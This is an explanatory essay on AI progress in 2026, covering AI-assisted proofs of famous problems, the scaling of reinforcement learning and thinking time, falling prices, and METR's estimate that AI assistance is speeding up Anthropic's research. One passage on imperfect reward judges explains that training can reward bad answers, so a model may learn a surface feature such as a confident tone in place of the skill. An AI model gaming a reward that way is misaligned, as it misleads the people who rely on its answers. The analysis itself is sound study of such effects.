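On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several Lean checkers. After such a check, people still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Two organisations that support Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day.

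Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he first worked with Claude on an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting where he might combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof has no readable version yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called his attempt to produce one, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, an "unreadable travesty of slop".

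### Could earlier models have found these proofs?

If a proof is new to mathematics, the model can't have copied it from its training data, but an earlier model might still have been able to find it. With unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, even GPT-3 would eventually produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The important questions are how many attempts an earlier model would need and how much they would cost.

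Suppose each attempt at a proof takes 100,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, so each attempt costs $1. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a proof would cost about $100 on average. At one success in a million, it would cost about $1 million, and at one in a billion, about $1 billion. A company might pay $1 million for a famous proof, so an older model that succeeds once in a million attempts could arguably already produce one, but most people would say that a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts couldn't.

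The type of checker matters too. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that polynomial maps with a certain property can always be reversed. Algebra software can check a counterexample by confirming that the map has the property and sends two different points to the same place. A system could therefore test a huge number of candidates with little computation. The unit distance proof needed expert readers, so sampling a million candidate proofs would have been useless without a good way to pick out the promising ones.

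The Riemann proof can't have come from repeated attempts at the whole proof. Even with one error per ten million lines, a 17-million-line proof would have no errors only 18% of the time. A system can instead split a proof into lemmas, smaller results that it proves along the way, and check each one separately. Suppose a proof has 1,000 lemmas and the model proves each one on 1% of attempts. It would get all of them right in a single pass about once in 10^2000 tries. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model needs about 100 attempts per lemma, or 100,000 in total.

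Repeated runs and a checker can therefore accomplish a lot once someone has a good plan. Finding the plan is harder, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will be useful. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Claude each supplied part of the plan. An older model might have proved many of the lemmas without coming up with Claude's late suggestion.

The best test would be to give older models the same problems, with the same tools and budget. For example, OpenAI could run o3 many times on the unit distance problem, both with and without a hint that Erdős was wrong. No such experiment seems to have been published. The two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis come closest, but they aren't a fair comparison because Alpöge guided the second, and the two may have used different versions of Claude and very different amounts of compute. One failure by the August system is also weak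 evidence, since it would probably have failed even if it had a 10% chance of success.

A solved problem is also weaker evidence of a model's ability if its developers tried many problems. Erdős posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. A company that announced only that success would make the model look far more capable than it was. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know how many problems the company had tried.

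Selection is less convincing as an explanation for everything that happened in 2026. Williams describes the unit distance result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Reasoning models had been available for well over a year by then. The next six months brought the Jacobian counterexample, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, 706 results that OpenAI released at once in October, and the Riemann proof. Companies were also putting more effort and money into mathematics, but given the number and importance of the results, the odds of success per attempt had probably improved a lot.

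Even so, that improvement can't be credited to reasoning training alone, because OpenAI's base models improved sharply in the same year, and so did scaffolds. The results are good evidence that the systems of 2026 can do things earlier systems couldn't practically do, but much weaker evidence for the expansion claim, which is about what RLVR adds to a fixed base model.

### Tasks without automatic checks

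Mathematics and programming are unusual because a program can often check the answer. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Whether that happens depends partly on how well skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

The main difficulty is finding a reliable reward. Yang and colleagues explain that creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated agent tasks can have several good outcomes, and which is best may depend on context or long-term effects. Developers can use a second model as a judge, but its score only approximates what people want. Paying people to judge every answer gets more expensive as answers get longer, and even experts may miss errors on the hardest tasks.

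An imperfect judge causes the most trouble where the model is weakest. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. If half of the model's answers are good, about 95% of the accepted answers will be good. If only 1% of the model's answers are good, about 17% of the accepted answers will be. Training then rewards many bad answers, and if they share a feature, such as a confident tone, the model may learn that feature instead of the skill.

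Researchers have also tried rewards that need no judge, such as how often a model's answers agree with each other. But if a model keeps making the same mistake, its answers will still agree, so the reward can reinforce the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that skills carry over between checkable tasks. In Karan and Du's experiments, training on maths problems alone also raised two Qwen models' scores in programming and science, though it lowered Phi's programming score. Evidence for uncheckable tasks is scarcer and less encouraging. Epoch AI found that reasoning models were hardly better than other models at writing fiction.

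The unit distance proof is a more hopeful sign that training on automatically checked tasks transfers to other work. It was a written argument that experts had to check, whereas a program can mark an AIME answer. But OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the model. If the training included written proofs graded by people or other models, the result would be weaker evidence of transfer.

Kambhampati thinks models mostly learn what the steps of a solution look like from a growing set of examples, without learning a general method, which is a reason to expect limited transfer. In a 2025 experiment, his group replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in some open models had little effect on their answers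 to maths questions. These results suggest that models don't always use the method they write out. But they don't show that models lack a general method, and they may not apply to the largest models.

A direct test would be to train one base model only on mathematics and code, then have judges compare its work before and after on tasks such as planning an event or editing an essay. The judges shouldn't know which version wrote what. Both versions would need the same basic training in following instructions, since otherwise the judges might prefer one just because it answers the question.

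## Do reinforcement learning and thinking time scale as predictably as pretraining?

Researchers can now forecast how a given reinforcement learning run will continue, but they have no formula for how much a larger model or a new set of problems will improve the results. More thinking time also raises scores fairly predictably, but the user pays for it on every task.

### The pretraining law

Subtracting c, the error that no amount of compute removes, from the pretraining curve L(C) = aC^b + c and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

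log(L − c) = log a + b log C.

The exponent b is negative, so multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same share of the remaining error. If b is −0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes 11% of the error, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each doubling of a model's size or training text lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

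Training compute is roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. A fuller version of the law treats the two separately:

L(N, D) = c + a₁/N^α + a₂/D^β.

The a₁ term is the error from a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the a₂ term is the error from training on too little text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a developer can fit the formula to many small runs and use it to choose the size of an expensive one.

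Pretraining scaling laws have a strong reputation, but Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that the two founding studies fitted curves to existing results and didn't test the predictions at larger scales. OpenAI later made a successful forecast for GPT-4, and DeepSeek tested such predictions at larger scales in 2024.

### OpenAI's two curves

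OpenAI published two charts with o1 that plot its single-attempt AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for compute used in thinking. The points in each chart lie close to a straight line, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor added a roughly fixed number of percentage points.

OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so outsiders can read ratios from the charts but not amounts. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord calculates that each axis covers about a hundredfold range. By his reading, 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and 100 times more for thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. A later chart, from the o3 launch video, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3.

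OpenAI likened this to the trend in pretraining, but the charts are weaker evidence than a pretraining law. They cover one type of exam and don't show whether the points come from a single training run or from several with different settings. AIME accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so the trend must flatten eventually, and the charts don't show where it would flatten on harder problems.

Models can also use inference compute to make more attempts instead of longer ones. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming contests and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. But this gain depended on automatic marking, like the earlier gains from resampling.

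### Predicting the rest of a training run

The largest public attempt to find a law for reinforcement learning on language models took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the climb is. In their longest run, B was about 1.7, which gives this pattern:

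| Compute as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |

That run trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers gave it 16 attempts at each of 1,000 other problems from the same collection. They fitted the S-curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law like those used for pretraining, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 100%. The S-curve also worked for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

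These are good forecasts over a short distance. They extend a run two or three times beyond the data, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss reached at least 10,000 times beyond its data. The long run had probably also made most of its gain by the halfway point, which makes the rest easier to predict.

The performance ceiling depends on the details of the training method. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a large gain given that three identical runs varied by at most 1.5 points either way. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a higher ceiling too, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that led early in training ended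 up behind.

More compute in these runs meant more passes through the same problems. The ceiling therefore applies to one model, one problem set and one method, not to reinforcement learning in general. Khatri and colleagues leave predicting the ceiling from model size, pretraining compute and the amount of training data to future work. Until that is possible, a company can forecast the final result of a run it has started but not the result of its next project, where all of these may change.

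### Later studies

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget of attempts. The budget equals the number of problems per update times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a million attempts would allow 3,906 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 61 updates with 512.

In experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, which used about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best number of attempts per problem rose steadily with the compute budget and then stopped rising. Groups of up to 2,048 attempts did no better than groups of 512, and the limit was lower on hard problems. A limit makes sense when the model and problems are fixed. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a group of 512 already has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one success.

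Larger groups mainly made the model more consistent on easy problems, which the base model solved on 30% to 60% of attempts. On hard problems, which the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, larger groups made the trained model more likely to find at least one solution. Cheng and colleagues call this "coverage expansion", but 16 attempts are far too few to show that the base model could not solve a problem.

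The best group size also varied with the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. A developer can expect the same general pattern in a new project but has to measure the values again.

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind made longer-range predictions, but for small networks playing two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted their laws to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and tested them with 10 and 100 times as much compute.

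The average game score didn't rise smoothly enough to predict, so the researchers converted the scores to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, by comparing how each pair of agents did on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute then added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. In both games, an agent with ten times the compute of another beats it about four times in five.

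With 10 times the compute, the predicted win rates were wrong by about 6 percentage points, too high in one game and too low in the other. With 100 times the compute, they were about 11 points too high in both. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only 98 Elo points, less than half the gain the law implied, so progress may have started to level off. The run still raised the best published Craftax score from 20.6% to 54.0%.

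Craftax also differed from pretraining, where the best model size usually grows with compute. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward, and largely stopped fighting. During this change, a smaller network beat a larger one with the same compute, apparently because it could reuse capacity from the skill it was dropping and practise more. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law can cover every reinforcement learning task. If they are right, a law fitted to maths problems may not hold for agents that use a computer.

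### One signal after thousands of tokens

Ord has a theoretical reason to expect poor scaling. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compares how much information a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, every token gives the model information about what actually came next. If all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, each would provide about 16 bits. Once the model knows how common each token is, that drops to about 11 bits, and Ord estimates about 3 for most of training. GPT-4's 1.3 bits per token on OpenAI's private code suggests that Ord's estimate is somewhat high for code, but not by enough to affect the argument.

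In RLVR, the model writes a whole answer and then learns only whether it passed. If it passes with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it passes or fails, it is at most a millionth of a bit. Figures like these are the basis for Ord's estimate of a 1,000- to 1,000,000-fold disadvantage.

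In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, each update uses 768 answers of up to 14,000 tokens, or up to 10.8 million tokens in all, and the rewards carry at most 768 bits. A model would get that much information from 256 tokens of ordinary text, at 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning therefore provides up to 42,000 times less information per token, which is well within Ord's range.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't follow that models learn little from reinforcement learning. Ord acknowledges that much of the information in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is nearly worthless, while it almost always matters whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can also give partial credit, though he doubts models could get more than a few useful bits per answer that way.

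How much information a model needs also depends on what it has to learn. Choosing the best of 1,000 approaches it already knows takes only about 10 bits. Zhang and colleagues' word-swapping experiment likewise recovered most of the gain from training by changing few tokens. Ord's argument is therefore a stronger objection to reinforcement learning as a way to teach a model new knowledge than as a way to help it use what it already knows. This fits the sharpening claim better than the expansion claim, although a model could still combine old skills into new solutions.

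Ord argues that reinforcement learning produces narrow gains, citing DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. The problem may be milder for language models, which start from much broader knowledge. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and code together, it improved at both along predictable curves. But this doesn't show that the model would improve at subjects it wasn't trained on.

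### Comparing training with thinking

Ord also uses OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from reinforcement learning with those from thinking time. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Raising a score from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute for thinking, or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

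He then compares both with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that such a step improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. By squaring 1,000, he concludes that the same gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

The 10,000-fold figure is roughly what the charts imply. A straight line through Ord's readings gives about 4,000-fold for the o1 chart and 7,000-fold for the o3 chart. But if the line in the o1 chart ran from 30% to 70% instead of 33% to 66%, that chart would give 1,000-fold. The million-fold figure is even less certain, because it combines this ratio with another rough one. It would be about 32,000-fold if reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as thinking, instead of twice as many.

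The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted suggests a very different ratio. With B at 1.7, moving from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes only about five times as much compute. Ord could still be right, because their curve describes one run approaching its own ceiling, while OpenAI's points may combine many changes in data and method. But the difference suggests that no single ratio describes reinforcement learning in general.

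Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate depends on a few data points and unnumbered axes. It notes that Khatri and colleagues' best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1. With compute on a logarithmic axis, doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed for the same improvement, so a 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently in 2024, because it was still a small part of the total cost.

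Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, letting it think longer often takes less extra compute than training it further. But it adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however long they thought. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models could make good use of about 30 times more tokens than their base models. Much of what training does is make longer thinking worthwhile, so training and thinking time aren't simple substitutes.

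### The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. The table gives the best public figures, all from 2025. The last column shows how much total training compute would rise if the developer increased reinforcement learning tenfold and left pretraining unchanged.

| Model | Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after a further tenfold increase |
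|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 1% | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 1.3 times |
| o3 | about 10% | 1.8 times |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | 5.5 times |

The most reliable figure is DeepSeek's, which Khatri and colleagues take from the company's own report of 100,000 GPU-hours. Ord's figures for o1 and o3 are illustrations that combine a guess about o1 with OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times more training compute. The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart in a launch video by its developer, xAI. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level.

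On these figures, early increases in reinforcement learning were good value even if it scales badly, because they added almost nothing to total training costs. Ord estimates that developers had increased the amount of reinforcement learning about a million-fold by late 2025 while at most doubling their training costs. Another million-fold increase would be impossible. For Grok 4, it would mean replacing each of 200,000 GPUs with five data centres as large as the one that trained the model.

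Ord concluded that reinforcement learning could grow only about tenfold more before further growth became expensive. With pretraining stalled, he thought only longer thinking would be left as a way to improve models. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, so pretraining hadn't stalled for good. More pretraining also makes the same amount of reinforcement learning a smaller share of total training compute, so the shares may have changed a lot since these estimates.

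### Paying once or paying every time

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but it pays for inference on every task. Suppose a model does a task for 10 cents and would do it better if it thought 30 times longer. The extra thinking would add $2.90 per task, so after about 34 million tasks it would have cost as much as a $100 million training run.

This difference matters most for agents. Ord notes in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens, counting both input and output, on each task in one of its test suites. At an assumed average of $2 per million tokens, that would cost up to $32 a task. With this allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

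However, the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching set scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that it fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

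In their main example, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. (They call the earlier model o3 but give a date before o3's release, so they may mean the smaller o3-mini.) Prices fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score. Two years later, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year.

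Part of this comes from models using fewer tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold.

Benchmark prices may exaggerate how fast prices are falling, because developers can train small, cheap models to do well on familiar kinds of questions. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted 21,024 posted prices for each model's quality and found that the resulting index fell by a factor of only about 2.1 a year (0.73 log points). Zhu followed posted prices across the market, while Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, which naturally gives a faster fall. Zhu's figure also depends on the choice of tests, since leaving out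 benchmarks that models might have seen in training changed it by 0.49 log points a year.

The differences affect how soon longer thinking could become affordable. The table shows how long each rate would take to offset a 30-fold increase in cost.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time to fall 30-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 5- to 10-fold | 18 to 25 months |
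| Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 4.7-fold | 26 months |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | 2.1-fold | 56 months |

Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. This is compatible with Roodman's result, because old tasks get cheaper even as buyers move to models that think longer and new abilities first appear at a high price. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, but at first only for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would reach $500 after two years, compared with more than six years at the rate of Zhu's index.

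## Did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

If reinforcement learning and longer thinking gave developers a new way to improve models, general measures of ability should have started rising faster around 2024, and two such measures did. A second speed-up seems to have begun at Anthropic in late 2025. Researchers disagree about whether it came from AI systems helping with research or from the same cause as the first.

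### How the two measures work

No single test can compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-5. Questions that challenged GPT-3.5 are too easy for GPT-5, and GPT-3.5 would fail nearly all the questions that challenge GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, from whatever results exist. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI used the formula

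P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. With a = 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 12% for a model two units below.

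The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. On any one test, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so a straight line is a reasonable picture of steady progress. But a scale that stretched the upper end would make the same results look like an acceleration.

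To estimate a model's time horizon, METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose β is 0.6 and the logarithms are in base 2. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

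The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column shows the doubling time that each pair of neighbouring rows implies.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.5 months |
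| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* likewise puts the doubling time at about 7 months before reasoning models and about 3.5 months afterwards. Epoch AI found a smaller change. Its trend was 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time only to 5 months. The table shows that horizons also doubled quickly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the comparison depends heavily on the starting point.

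METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. It held fairly well except for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

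This makes the speed-up after o1 more convincing. Horizons doubled only every six months between GPT-4 and o1, while models were passing through the easy range, and doubled faster from o1 onwards, even though models then had to cover the harder range.

### Eight curves tested on later data

A line with a bend in it always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit doesn't show that progress sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter test, fitting eight curves to the early part of each record and measuring how well each curve predicted later models' results.

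| Curve | Formula for ability y at time t | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and slope |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break between them | The slope may change at some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
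| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite at date t₀ |

They applied these to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, their maths index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Because the second measure is a logarithm, a straight line on it means the time horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means it is growing faster than exponentially.

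For the ECI, the researchers first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and recorded the curves' errors on later models. They then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves each time, until they reached the end of the data. For the other measures, the first cut-off ranged from January 2024 to January 2025. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

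Companies also release models more often than they used to, which can look like faster progress. The researchers therefore prepared four versions of the data. One version used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases of three companies, and two used the best score available on each day. They also left out individual models, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, to see whether a different curve would fit best. The broad conclusions didn't change.

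On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, the reasoning split performed best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the study is much better evidence that progress accelerated than for any particular rate. The researchers chose their candidates in 2026, when they knew how well reasoning models had done, so even this test is easier than a real forecast.

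WeirdML was the exception, with no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

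The exception matters because the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, the areas that reinforcement learning targets. The study does not show whether progress on other work sped up.

A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. There was also an initial jump in scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, scored 139.7 less than a month later. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months.

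### A break before o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted a trend with a change of slope to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before that release. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started the speed-up.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the method. A fit of this kind usually makes its two lines meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose ability rises by 6 points a year until September 2024, jumps by 4 points when reasoning models arrive, and then rises by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one in March 2024, half a year before the jump. A fit that requires the lines to meet therefore tends to put the bend well before the real change.

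But non-reasoning models also began to improve faster in 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's later scores for models that set a record among non-reasoning models.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

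The average of 6 points a year combines a year with almost no progress and a year with a gain of 11 points. The 11-point gain is not far below the 14 points a year for reasoning models.

Several things could explain this. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on checkable problems before they trained models to write long chains of thought. *DeepSeekMath* described GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in early 2024. A company could have used something similar on code or maths and released the result as a non-reasoning model. Developers may also have cleaned up their pretraining data, or trained later non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models had written. More pretraining compute could also have contributed, since GPT-4.5 used far more than its predecessors.

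Progress may also have been unusually slow in 2023. GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors when it came out, and they took about a year to catch up. If so, the faster progress in 2024 was partly a return to normal. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, progress was much steadier than it appears in the table.

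The evidence for a jump with the first reasoning models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caused the whole increase in the rate of progress. Reinforcement learning could still be the main cause of both, if companies were using it before they released models that reason at length. The companies haven't published enough about their 2024 training for outsiders to check.

### Could the measures share a flaw?

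The ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up, but they aren't independent evidence, because both rely mainly on tasks with clear answers, which developers can train for. If companies began aiming their training more closely at benchmark-style problems around 2024, both measures would rise faster even if models became no more useful.

As models improve, benchmark designers retire tests that models have solved and write new ones around what models can nearly do. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on LessWrong, suggests that this could push scores on an index like the ECI towards straight lines, whatever the underlying trend. Few tests are useful for both old and new models, so Epoch AI has to join many short records into one long one. An error at a join would change the apparent pace of progress on one side of it.

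Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that benchmarks overstate how well models do ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts recent ECI scores into time horizons and compares them with the length of real tasks that models could complete. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the conversion adds its own errors. The gap also doesn't prove that the speedup was an illusion, since both kinds of horizon could have started growing faster in 2024. The internal records Naam uses are too recent to show whether they did.

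Another problem with the time horizon is that models now complete nearly all of the original tasks, so it is better evidence about 2024 than about 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the old benchmark as mostly saturated for measuring horizons at 50% reliability. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

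### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

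METR's main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

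When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this substantially uncertain. If 80% is right, Anthropic without AI assistance would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster trend began (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

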